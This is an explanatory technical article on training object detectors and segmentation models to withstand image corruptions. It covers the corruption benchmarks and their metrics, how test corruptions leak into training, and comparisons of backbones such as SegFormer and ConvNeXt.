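# Training Object Detectors and Segmentation Models to Withstand Image Corruptions

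## What corruptions do to detectors and segmentation models

Object detection and image segmentation are computer vision tasks in which a model must both locate and identify things in an image. An object detector draws a box around each object and assigns it a class name and a confidence score. A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel with a class such as road, car or sky, while an instance segmentation model outlines each separate object with its own mask. Researchers call these tasks dense prediction because they require many localized predictions per image, whereas an image classifier makes a single prediction for the whole image.

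Most detectors and segmentation models learn from clean, well-lit photographs. Their accuracy drops, often by half or more, on images with sensor noise, motion blur, heavy compression, fog or snow, even when a person can still read those images fairly easily. Such degradations are usually called common corruptions. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them from adversarial noise, which consists of tiny pixel changes that an attacker computes against a particular model. Common corruptions are visible and occur regardless of which model processes the image.

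### The parts of a model and how it learns

A detector has a backbone, which turns the image into grids of features (numbers describing what is present near each location), and a head, which turns those features into boxes and class scores. In segmentation models, the second part is usually called the decoder. Faster R-CNN, the detector used in most of the older measurements, commonly has a feature pyramid between the backbone and head that combines coarse and fine grids, so that the features represent both large and small objects. A small network then proposes regions that may hold an object, and the head classifies each region and adjusts its box. Mask R-CNN adds a branch that draws a mask inside each box. DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation model, runs the backbone's output through filters at several scales and combines the result with features from an early layer before the decoder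 labels the pixels.

Training normally has two steps. In pretraining, the backbone learns from a large image collection, traditionally ImageNet, which holds over a million photographs with one class label each. In fine-tuning, developers attach a new head and train the model on images labeled with boxes or masks. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. At the other extreme, developers freeze the backbone and train only the head.

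### Accuracy on clean images

Both standard scores use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

For detection, a predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold. Lowering the confidence cut-off lets more boxes through, which raises recall (the share of true objects found) and usually lowers precision (the share of boxes that are correct). Average precision, or AP, is the area under the curve of precision against recall, averaged over classes. The PASCAL VOC dataset uses AP50, which has an IoU threshold of 0.5. COCO and Cityscapes use a stricter AP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives higher scores to tighter boxes.

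For semantic segmentation the score is mean IoU, or mIoU. For each class $k$ one counts pixels:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_k = \frac{TP_k}{TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}$$

Here $TP_k$ counts the pixels correctly labeled as class $k$, $FP_k$ counts those wrongly labeled as class $k$, and $FN_k$ counts the pixels of class $k$ that the model missed. mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes.

### The corruptions and their severities

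The standard set of corruptions comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for classifiers that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It has 15 corruptions in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Real sensors produce noise mostly in low light.
- Blur: defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness (some authors file brightness under digital).
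- Digital: contrast changes, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption comes at five severities, from mild to extreme. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues adapted the corruption code to images of any shape and applied it to the test images of PASCAL VOC (everyday photographs, 20 classes), COCO (everyday scenes, 80 classes) and Cityscapes (street scenes shot from a car). The resulting datasets are called PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. The benchmark's rules forbid training on any of the 15 corruptions.

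Their summary score is mean performance under corruption:

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{15 \times 5}\,\sum_{c=1}^{15}\,\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}$$

$P_{c,s}$ is the dataset's usual score on test images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$. With 15 corruptions at five severities each, mPC is the plain average of 75 test runs. Relative performance under corruption is the share of clean accuracy that survives:

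$$\mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone (a 50-layer convolutional network) scored 80.5 AP50 on clean PASCAL VOC images and 48.6 on corrupted ones, so its rPC is 48.6 / 80.5 = 60.4%. rPC should be reported with both scores, because a detector with a higher rPC can still be less accurate on both clean and corrupted images. For example, a detector with 20 AP on clean images and 14 on corrupted ones has an rPC of 70%, while a detector with 36 and 18 has an rPC of only 50%.

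Corruptions at the same severity level can change an image by very different amounts, and a higher level doesn't always change it more. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) compared corrupted COCO images with their originals, using measures including the peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher means closer to the original). At severity 5, the ratio is 10.6 decibels for Gaussian noise and 24.4 for JPEG compression. By this measure, elastic warping moves images further from the originals at severity 1 (14.4) than at severity 5 (18.2). Severity levels are therefore just settings in code, and an average over them mixes quite different amounts of damage.

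The size of the pixel change doesn't predict how much a corruption harms a detector. Fog and brightness change the whole image but preserve local structure, and detectors handle them fairly well. Impulse noise changes few pixels but does drastic harm. Across the PASCAL-C corruptions, Michaelis and colleagues found a weak correlation (r = 0.45) in the opposite direction from what one would expect, with detectors retaining more accuracy when the pixel change was larger.

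### How much accuracy goes missing

Michaelis and colleagues reported the following 2019 baselines for models with a ResNet-50 backbone. Some ratios differ by 0.1 from those calculated from the rounded scores.

| Test images | Model and output | Score | Clean | mPC | rPC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN, boxes | AP50 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN, boxes | AP | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2 |
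| Cityscapes | Faster R-CNN, boxes | AP | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4 |
| COCO | Mask R-CNN, masks | AP | 34.2 | 16.8 | 49.1 |
| Cityscapes | Mask R-CNN, masks | AP | 32.7 | 10.0 | 30.5 |

The PASCAL row looks better partly because AP50 accepts loosely fitting boxes. COCO and Cityscapes are both scored with the same stricter metric, but under corruption the same detector keeps half its accuracy on COCO and a third on Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes as a reason for the difference.

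Natural conditions did less damage in the same study, at least in the data it used. A Faster R-CNN trained on clear-weather images from BDD100k, a large American driving dataset, scored 27.8 AP in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. The rain result is weak evidence, since many of the "rainy" images just show wet roads. A model trained on daytime images fell from 30.0 AP by day to 21.5 at night. In the densest simulated fog on Cityscapes, accuracy fell from 36.4 to 18.7. The synthetic benchmark is therefore a stress test, and its averages shouldn't be read as a forecast of performance in ordinary wet weather.

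Semantic segmentation models have the same weakness, and their accuracy varies even more from one corruption to another. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, trained DeepLabv3+ on clean Cityscapes images. With a ResNet-50 backbone, it scored 76.6 mIoU on clean images, 58.5 under motion blur, 55.9 in fog, 27.4 under JPEG compression, 12.0 in snow and 6.5 under Gaussian noise. The Gaussian noise figure excludes the two worst severities, so the average over all severities would presumably be even lower. GSCNN, the most accurate model on clean images in their comparison, scored 80.9 mIoU on those images and 2.6 under impulse noise. However, a blur that they simulated from the optics of a real automotive camera lowered the ResNet-50 model's score by less than two points, compared with 20 for the benchmark's defocus blur.

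Newer detectors have narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted performance but have not closed it. On Cityscapes-C, *GIFT* (2026) reports that a conventional Faster R-CNN scored 42.2 on clean images and 15.4 under corruption, using a metric it describes as AP50. The same head on a frozen DINOv2 backbone, a large transformer pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, scored 44.0 and 29.3, which raises rPC from 36% to about 67%. Gaussian noise still reduced the DINOv2 version's score to 14.5.

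Current models vary widely in how well they withstand corruptions. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects named in a text prompt, on pixelated COCO images. The large version of YOLO-World fell from 45.4 AP to 10.1, while one of the largest GLEE models fell only from 62.0 to 52.8. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) also found that YOLO-World's AP was close to zero under severe noise and pixelation. Averages hide much of the variation between corruption types. On PASCAL-C, *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO at 75.9 AP50 in fog and 20.1 under glass blur.

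Detectors can also fail without any warning. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) observed that accuracy fell steadily with corruption severity in four recent real-time detectors: YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR. They warn that a detector may return few or no boxes for a badly degraded image. If it returns none, the output looks the same as it would for an empty street.

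### Remedies from image classification

Researchers worked on corrupted images for classifiers first, and most of the training methods for detection and segmentation descend from that work.

- Stylized-ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer has replaced each photograph's texture with that of a painting. Texture no longer gives the class away, so the network has to rely more on shape.
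- AugMix applies several random chains of simple operations to an image, such as rotation and contrast changes, and blends the results with the original. An extra loss term pushes the network to give the same prediction for all versions.
- ANT, short for adversarial noise training, trains a small noise generator to produce the noise that most confuses the classifier, and trains the classifier on that noise at the same time.
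- DeepAugment sends images through an image-to-image network whose internal weights have random distortions, which produces odd but recognizable pictures.
- PRIME draws random transformations from three broad families (spatial warps, colour changes and frequency filters) and mixes them.
- Adversarial training uses images with small pixel changes computed to maximize the model's error.

Studies of classifiers usually report mean corruption error, which is the error rate on each corruption divided by a fixed baseline network's error rate, then averaged across corruptions. Lower is better. In a comparison in *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), AugMix cut a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.8 and slightly raised its clean accuracy. The evidence for adversarial training is less consistent, even for classifiers. *Benchmarking the Robustness of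 Semantic Segmentation Models with Respect to Common Corruptions* (Kamann and Rother, 2020) cites one group that found it helps against many corruptions and another that found it makes corruption robustness worse.

### Why a classifier's gains may not carry over

There is a decent argument that methods that make a classifier's backbone more robust should also help detectors and segmentation models, which use the same backbones. Pathak and colleagues found that detectors with similar backbones lose similar shares of their accuracy under corruption, largely regardless of the architecture built on top. The argument could still fail for several reasons.

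Labels in dense prediction depend on position. A photograph of a dog can keep its class label after a rotation or a warp, but a box or mask will be in the wrong place unless it moves with the pixels. This matters for AugMix and PRIME, which both use operations that shift pixels. The test sets also contain this mistake. As Becker and colleagues point out, elastic warping moves the image but leaves the ground-truth boxes where they were, so part of the measured drop in performance comes from mismatched labels. Kamann and Rother avoided the problem in their lens-distortion test by warping the image and labels together.

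Small objects matter far more in detection and segmentation than on ImageNet, where a typical photograph has one main subject. A few pixels of blur hardly alter a dog that fills the frame, but they can erase a distant pedestrian. On pixelated COCO images, Pathak and colleagues found that models were much more robust on objects of at least 96 by 96 pixels than on those of at most 32 by 32. Detectors also held up well with one object in the image but got worse as the number rose above three, up to about ten. Surprisingly, overlap between objects made hardly any difference. About 42% of COCO's objects fall in the smallest size class, compared with roughly 10% in ODinW-13, a collection of 13 detection datasets. The same models kept nearly twice as large a share of their accuracy on ODinW-13 as on COCO.

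In the 2019 baselines, corruptions reduced mask accuracy only slightly more than box accuracy, even though blur and noise affect the boundary pixels that a mask has to get right. On COCO, masks kept 49.1% of their clean accuracy and boxes about 50%. The masks came from Mask R-CNN, which finds a box and then segments the object inside it, so this comparison is weak evidence about models that label each pixel directly.

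Robustness methods designed for classifiers harden the backbone, but the proposal network, head and decoder are trained from scratch, normally on clean images only, and can add weaknesses of their own. When Kamann and Rother replaced the module that combines scales in DeepLabv3+ with one that an automated search had tuned for clean accuracy, performance on corrupted images dropped significantly.

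Full fine-tuning on clean images may overwrite the robustness a backbone gained in pretraining. *GIFT* presents evidence that unconstrained updates disturb the relations between pretrained features and that this worsens detection in unfamiliar conditions. Its frozen DINOv2 result is consistent with that account but can't prove it, because the two backbones also differ in size and pretraining data. Other results are mixed. Michaelis and colleagues found that stylized images helped less in pretraining than in the final training, as would be expected if fine-tuning overwrites robustness. But in a comparison by Pathak and colleagues, RegionCLIP, an open-vocabulary detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, kept 55% of its accuracy under pixelation after fine-tuning on clean COCO images, up from 35% before. For FIBER, a transformer-based detector, the share barely changed, from 62% to 63%.

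## Setting up the tests before training

Comparing backbones, pretrained weights and augmentations requires scoring models on the corrupted images many times, and each round of scoring is a chance to tune to those particular corruptions. It's safer to decide before training which corruptions may influence development, which ones appear only in the final test, and how to average the scores.

In the original detection benchmark, Michaelis and colleagues hold out the 15 corruptions for the final test, which means developers may not use them in training or tuning. They supply four others for validation, to guide choices during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (drops on the lens) and saturate (a change in color intensity).

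The rule exists because a network can learn to cope with one corruption without getting better at others. Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning a classifier on one type of corruption did not help it with other types. Training on the test corruptions would raise mPC, but the higher score would be little evidence of how well the model handles damage that the developers had not anticipated.

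### How test corruptions leak in

Test corruptions need to be kept out of the choice of training settings as well as the training images. Painting-by-Numbers is a segmentation method that blends training images with flat, randomly colored versions of their label maps. In *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020) draw the blending weight at random from a range they chose by testing on Gaussian noise. The range was 0.70 to 0.99 for two backbones and 0.50 to 0.99 for three others. Gaussian noise is also one of the corruptions in their results, and the method does best on noise. With an Xception-41 backbone (a convolutional network), mIoU under Gaussian noise rose from 27.9 to 46.9.

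Choosing one range probably can't produce a 19-point gain by itself. Scores also rose in fog (57.6 to 65.7) and under brightness changes (63.6 to 73.4), neither of which influenced the choice. The choice more likely biased the balance between corruptions. The same model fell from 38.5 to 15.7 under JPEG compression, and a range chosen on a more varied validation set might have produced a smaller gain on noise but a smaller loss on JPEG.

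Pretraining can also expose a model to the test corruptions. Image collections scraped from the web already contain blurred photographs and compression artifacts. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are therefore familiar to models trained on such collections, so high scores may partly reflect exposure. They designed six new distortions to be unfamiliar even to these models and found that the best models now match or beat the best human observers on these, so exposure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, if a backbone was pretrained on web images, corruptions can be held out only from fine-tuning and tuning.

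### Augmentations that resemble the test

An augmentation can also leak a test corruption into training by resembling it. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, first showed this with small classifiers that were tested on motion blur but had not trained on it. Those trained with shifts, shears or rotations did much better than the baseline, while those trained with color operations did not. The training recipe overlaid several transformed copies of an image, and overlaid shifted copies look a lot like blur.

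To measure resemblance, they represented each transformation $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it causes in the last-layer features of a network trained without special augmentation. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\,\bigl\lVert f(a) - \bar{f}_c \bigr\rVert$$

where $A$ is a large sample of transformations from the scheme and $\bar{f}_c$ is the average of $f$ over random instances of the corruption. They compared this distance with the test error for 512 schemes built from nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so schemes that came closer to a corruption generally had lower error on it. Brightness was an exception.

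The formula uses the closest sample rather than the average one because a few similar training images are enough to lower error on a corruption. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise was almost absent from the mixture. Even a rare operation in an augmentation pipeline can therefore prepare the model for a test corruption that was meant to be unseen.

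They then built a second test from ten corruptions that were as unlike those of ImageNet-C as possible, including checkerboard patterns, sparkles and several unusual kinds of noise. They set the severities so that both tests would be about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table shows the error rates of ResNet-50 classifiers. AutoAugment uses combinations of operations that an automated search selected for accuracy on clean images, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image.

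| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on dissimilar corruptions (%) | Gain over baseline on each test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 and 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 and 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 and 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 and 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 and 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 and 6.7 |
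| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 and 9.4 |

Every method's gain shrank on the new test. Patch Gaussian, the narrowest method, lost nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of theirs. The new test doesn't seem to be harder in general, because five models whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as architecture or more training data, showed no consistent drop. Resemblance to the corruptions can't fully explain the smaller gains, because the benefit of stylized images also shrank, even though they look unlike any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that stylization mostly helps against fine-grained, high-frequency damage, which is less common in the new set.

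The remaining gains also depended heavily on which corruptions the set included. Without two of the ten corruptions, Patch Gaussian's error would be 57.2%, against a baseline of 57.4%. These results all come from classifiers. I expect detectors to behave similarly, because the argument concerns the images rather than the type of output, but the experiments don't establish that.

The same concern applies to the four standard validation corruptions. Mintun and colleagues note that these closely resemble the test corruptions, so a good validation score does not show that a model can handle unfamiliar corruptions. They recommend choosing validation corruptions that are unlike the test corruptions.

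For detectors, the software library released by Becker and colleagues is one source of dissimilar corruptions, including 16 simulated camera and system failures such as an obstructed lens, a broken sensor and memory faults. Each corruption needs to be checked before use, because some may have little effect. In another of the library's distortion families, the color shift and quantization operations left COCO images practically unchanged at all five severities, so including them would inflate the average score with results from nearly clean images.

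### Why published scores often can't be compared

Cityscapes-C refers to at least two different tests. The detection version has 15 corruptions at five severities. The segmentation version comes from Kamann and Rother, who used 19 corruptions, 16 of them from the ImageNet-C code. Later segmentation work such as Painting-by-Numbers kept those 16, which include all four standard validation corruptions but not zoom blur, pixelation or elastic warping. Someone who tunes on those four and then reports results on the 16 has tuned on a quarter of the test.

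Segmentation papers also drop the strongest noise. Kamann and Rother average only the three mildest levels of each noise type, while Painting-by-Numbers excludes every level with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10. The second rule leaves only the mildest level of Gaussian and impulse noise and the two mildest levels of shot and speckle noise, according to the ratios Kamann and Rother list for Cityscapes.

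Both papers report results for a clean-trained DeepLabv3+ with an Xception-41 backbone. The clean score and all 12 scores outside the noise group are identical, but the mIoU under Gaussian noise is 17.0 in the first paper and 27.9 in the second. The average over the 16 corruptions is 42.2 in the first and 44.6 in the second, although the model appears to be the same.

COCO-C is no better defined. Becker and colleagues found several datasets with that name:

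- The version by Michaelis and colleagues applies every corruption at every severity to every image.
- Another gives each image just one corruption at one severity.
- A third uses simulated camera damage instead of the ImageNet-C corruptions.

Corruptions with the same name can differ in strength. At severity 1, ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur gives COCO images a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 27.5 decibels, while a version from image-quality research leaves them practically unchanged. Saving corrupted images as compressed files can also alter the scores, especially for fine-grained corruptions, so Mintun and colleagues applied corruptions in memory.

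The baseline and the new model should go through the same test code, and scores copied from other papers should be treated as rough context.

### Means, worst cases and ratios

mPC can rise while a model gets worse at something important. An alternative is to score the worst corruption. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a large comparison of segmentation models and detectors, uses

$$\mathrm{GAM}_s = \min_{c} P_{c,s}$$

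which is the lowest mIoU or AP across all corruptions $c$ at one severity $s$, with severity 3 used for the main results.

A training method can raise a model's average score across corruptions while lowering its worst score. For the Xception-41 model, Painting-by-Numbers raised the average over the 16 corruptions from 44.6 to 50.8, with about two thirds of the gain coming from the four noise types. But the lowest score for any corruption fell from 18.2 (snow) to 15.7 (JPEG compression). The low JPEG score would matter to a developer whose camera compresses images heavily.

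A weakness of worst-case scores is that a single corruption decides them. In *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, all the detectors had very low worst-case scores because they almost completely failed on a few corruptions, such as motion blur and fog simulated with scene depth. When every model is near zero, the score hardly separates them. The benchmark's main findings were the same with averages, so it is reasonable to rank models by their mean score and report the worst case beside it.

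rPC is riskier as a target, since it can rise while a detector gets worse. This happened when Michaelis and colleagues trained a COCO detector only on stylized images: rPC rose from 50.2% to 65.6% while mPC fell from 18.2 to 14.1. Their benchmark ranks models by mPC and requires clean accuracy and rPC alongside it.

### How much scores vary between training runs

Two training runs with identical settings give different scores, because the random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the images. *LUMA* (2026), a segmentation benchmark, measured this on clean images by training five models with three seeds each. The standard deviation was 0.11 mIoU on Cityscapes and 0.49 on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes. If one run has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two independent runs has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and chance alone produces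 a difference larger than

$$1.96\,\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.8\,\sigma$$

in about 5% of cases. That is 0.3 mIoU on Cityscapes and 1.4 on ADE20K.

Scores may vary much more between seeds on corrupted images than on clean ones. *Suppress and Diversify* reports results for a ResNet-18 classifier trained with its robustness method under eight different seeds. Clean accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 68.5%, but accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. All eight runs beat the baseline's 32.9%, so the method seems to help, but the estimated gain ranges from 1.3 to 4.7 points depending on the seed. The standard deviation is about 1.0 point on corrupted images, roughly seven times that on clean images. If detectors vary this much, a single-run improvement of one or two points in mPC is weak evidence that a method works.

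### What to log

The test code, list of corruptions and severities belong with every result. For each model, the log should hold:

- **Clean accuracy**, measured with the same code as the corrupted scores.
- **mPC**, with a note of any severity levels left out.
- **Every corruption type separately**, which also gives the worst case.
- **Object size for detectors and class for segmentation models.** With a ResNet-50 backbone, Painting-by-Numbers lowered clean mIoU by only half a point, but the share of train pixels that the model found fell from 70.7% to 59.6%.
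- **Variation over seeds**, with at least three runs each for the baseline and the final candidate where the budget allows.

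## Choosing the backbone

Replacing an older ResNet with a recent backbone has produced some of the largest gains on corrupted images, and it usually raises clean accuracy too. The cause of these gains is hard to establish because newer backbones tend to come with newer training recipes, more parameters and more pretraining data, and most published comparisons change several of these at once.

The best-known example is SegFormer, a semantic segmentation model. In *SegFormer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the largest version of the model averages 65.8 mIoU on Cityscapes-C, compared with 43.2 for the best convolutional network (CNN) in the same table.

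### How SegFormer works

SegFormer's backbone is a transformer, a network that treats an image as a set of patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, known as a token, and exchanges information between tokens through self-attention. Three learned linear maps give every token a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key produces a weight, and the first token's new content is the weighted average of all the values:

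$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d$ is the dimension of each key. The softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. A convolution, by contrast, combines only neighboring positions, and its weights are the same for every image.

Earlier vision transformers used separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels. SegFormer takes a 7-by-7-pixel window every four pixels, so neighboring patches overlap and the grid of tokens has a quarter of the image's height and width. Before each of the three later stages, a 3-by-3 window moves across the grid two positions at a time and merges the tokens inside it, which halves the grid's height and width. The four stages therefore produce features at 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the image's resolution.

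Attention on the fine grids would be very expensive, because each of $N$ queries needs a comparison with $N$ keys. SegFormer shortens the list of keys and values by a factor $R$. It joins every $R$ tokens into one long vector, then applies a learned linear map that brings the vector back to the normal length. The cost falls accordingly:

$$O(N^2) \;\rightarrow\; O\!\left(\frac{N^2}{R}\right)$$

$R$ is 64, 16, 4 and 1 in the four stages. For a 1024 by 1024 pixel crop, the size Xie and colleagues used on Cityscapes, the first stage has 65,536 tokens. Full attention would need about 4.3 billion weights, while the shortened version has 1,024 keys and needs 67 million. The other stages also have 1,024 keys each.

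Attention by itself takes no account of where a token sits in the image. Most vision transformers add a positional encoding, a learned pattern of numbers that marks each location, but this has a fixed size and needs stretching when the test images are larger than the training images. SegFormer leaves it out and puts a 3-by-3 convolution into the small network that follows each attention layer:

$$x_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{MLP}\bigl(\mathrm{GELU}(\mathrm{Conv}_{3\times3}(\mathrm{MLP}(x_{\text{in}})))\bigr) + x_{\text{in}}$$

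Here an MLP is a layer that processes each token separately, and GELU is a standard nonlinear function. The convolution pads the grid's borders with zeros, and the network can use this padding to determine positions.

The decoder is unusually simple. It uses linear layers to bring the four sets of features to the same length, then enlarges them all to 1/4 resolution and stacks them. Another linear layer mixes the stacked features, and a final one predicts a class for each position. In SegFormer-B5, the largest version, the decoder has only about 4% of the parameters.

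### Which parts might explain the robustness

Several of these parts could help with corrupted images. A weighted average over many tokens can cancel noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel. Overlapping windows put most pixels into more than one token. Coarse features may survive a corruption that destroys fine detail. However, Xie and colleagues tested the individual parts only on clean images.

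The closest they came to testing robustness was varying the image size. They compared a version with positional encoding to one with the 3-by-3 convolution, first on 768-by-768 windows and then on whole Cityscapes images of 1024 by 2048 pixels. mIoU fell from 77.3 to 74.0 with positional encoding, but only from 80.5 to 79.8 with the convolution. This is good evidence that the convolution helps with changes in resolution, which is a different problem from noise or snow.

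Xie and colleagues also tested the decoder on ADE20K. With B2, the third smallest of SegFormer's six backbones, it scored 45.4 mIoU using all four stages and 43.1 using only the coarsest. With a ResNet-50, it scored 34.7, although that model had slightly more parameters. They attribute the difference to the transformer's larger effective receptive field, the area of the image that noticeably influences one output. A simple decoder can't supply context that a ResNet's features lack. None of these experiments shows which part protects the model from corruption, and the paper doesn't compare overlapping patches with separate ones.

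### The Cityscapes-C results

The table below averages the scores Xie and colleagues report within each group of four corruptions. Xie and colleagues count brightness as a digital corruption. As in other segmentation work, the noise scores cover only the three mildest severity levels.

| Model | Clean | Blur | Noise | Digital | Weather | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 55.1 | 20.1 | 48.2 | 34.4 | 39.4 |
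| DeepLabv3+, Xception-71 | 78.6 | 59.4 | 21.6 | 53.5 | 38.4 | 43.2 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 54.8 | 9.9 | 55.1 | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 82.4 | 67.9 | 61.6 | 74.4 | 59.4 | 65.8 |

SegFormer-B5 beats every CNN in the original table on every corruption. It keeps 80% of its clean accuracy, compared with 51% for DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101. Noise accounts for about 39% of the gap between those two models but only a quarter of the corruptions. SegFormer-B5 is still clearly weak in snow, where it scores 40.7, about half its clean score, and in frost, where it scores 49.9.

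Xie and colleagues describe the improvement as up to 588% on Gaussian noise. That figure matches a comparison with ICNet, a network designed for speed, which scored 8.4 against SegFormer-B5's 57.8. The gain over GSCNN, which scored 5.5, is even larger. The strongest CNN on Gaussian noise, DeepLabv3+ with Xception-41, scored 17.0, which makes the gain over it 240%. Percentage gains over such low scores are not very informative, but a lead of 40.8 points over the strongest CNN is impressive. Xie and colleagues also report a gain of up to 295% in snow, which matches no row of their table. The gain over the best CNN in snow, which scored 19.3, is 111%.

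A more serious problem is that Xie and colleagues copied the CNN scores from Kamann and Rother's earlier benchmark, whose models had different training recipes. DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101 has a clean score of 77.1 in Xie and colleagues' corruption table but 80.9 in their main Cityscapes comparison. Part of that difference may come from averaging predictions over several image sizes, which raises SegFormer-B5's score from 82.4 to 84.0. The rest suggests that a better-trained DeepLabv3+ was available, and it might also have done better on corrupted images.

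In the same paper, the more robust SegFormer-B5 was also faster than DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101, processing 2.5 Cityscapes images per second compared with 1.2.

### Separating architecture from recipe

*Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the missing comparisons, starting with classifiers. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 reached 38.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C. ViT-S, a small vision transformer, reached 58.0% with a training recipe from DeiT, another transformer. The recipe's strong augmentation blends pairs of images, pastes pieces of one image into another, erases random rectangles, and applies random color and geometric changes.

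They then improved the ResNet-50 step by step. The DeiT recipe raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C to 43.9%. Adding squeeze-and-excitation, a module that strengthens or weakens whole feature channels depending on the image, raised it to 50.1%. A different method of shrinking the feature grid brought it to 52.1%. The final ResNet-50 and the ViT-S had almost the same clean accuracy, at 80.2% and 79.9%, but the transformer was still 5.9 points ahead on corrupted images.

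On these numbers, the recipe accounts for 5.1 points of the original 19.2-point gap and changes to the ResNet's design account for 8.2. This split is uncertain because another table in the same paper reports 50.6% on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 with the same recipe and 79% clean accuracy, which would raise the recipe's share to 11.8 points. The recipe was developed for transformers and may not be the best one for a ResNet. Some of its random changes, such as those to brightness and contrast, also resemble test corruptions.

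Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned backbones for segmentation and detection on clean images and tested them on corrupted ones. The backbones in the next table have 22 to 29 million parameters, and all the detectors use a Mask R-CNN head. Both tests use the 16 corruptions from Kamann and Rother's segmentation benchmark, so the COCO-C scores are not comparable with those of Michaelis and colleagues. The Cityscapes scores for ResNet-50 again come from Kamann and Rother.

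| Backbone | Main operation | Cityscapes clean (mIoU) | Cityscapes-C | COCO clean (AP) | COCO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolution | 76.6 | 36.8 | 39.9 | 21.3 |
| Swin-T | attention within windows | 78.1 | 47.3 | 46.0 | 29.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolution | 79.0 | 54.4 | – | – |
| DeiT-S | attention over the whole image | 76.0 | 55.3 | 40.0 | 26.9 |
| SegFormer-B2 | attention with shortened keys | 81.0 | 59.6 | – | – |
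| FAN-S-Hybrid | convolution, then attention | 81.5 | 66.4 | 49.1 | 35.5 |

ConvNeXt-T is a CNN with a modernized design and training recipe and no self-attention. On Cityscapes-C, it beats the older ResNet-50 by 17.6 points, about three quarters of the 22.8-point gain from SegFormer-B2, a transformer of similar size. It also beats Swin-T, another transformer, by 7.1 points. The common claim that transformers are robust and CNNs are not oversimplifies these results.

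Averages can also hide large differences between backbones. The average scores of ConvNeXt-T and DeiT-S on Cityscapes-C are within a point of each other, but in snow DeiT-S scores 41.2 and ConvNeXt-T 25.0. In fog, ConvNeXt-T leads by 74.2 to 63.8.

The ranking of backbones for detection depends on the measure. DeiT-S matches ResNet-50 on clean COCO images and beats it by 5.6 AP on corrupted ones, which suggests a real gain in robustness. It also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy (rPC) than Swin-T does, 67% against 64%. But Swin-T starts from a much higher clean score and is still 2.4 AP ahead under corruption, so it is the better choice of the two for finding objects in corrupted images. For segmentation on Cityscapes-C, DeiT-S is 8 points ahead of Swin-T, so a ranking of backbones for segmentation may not hold for detection.

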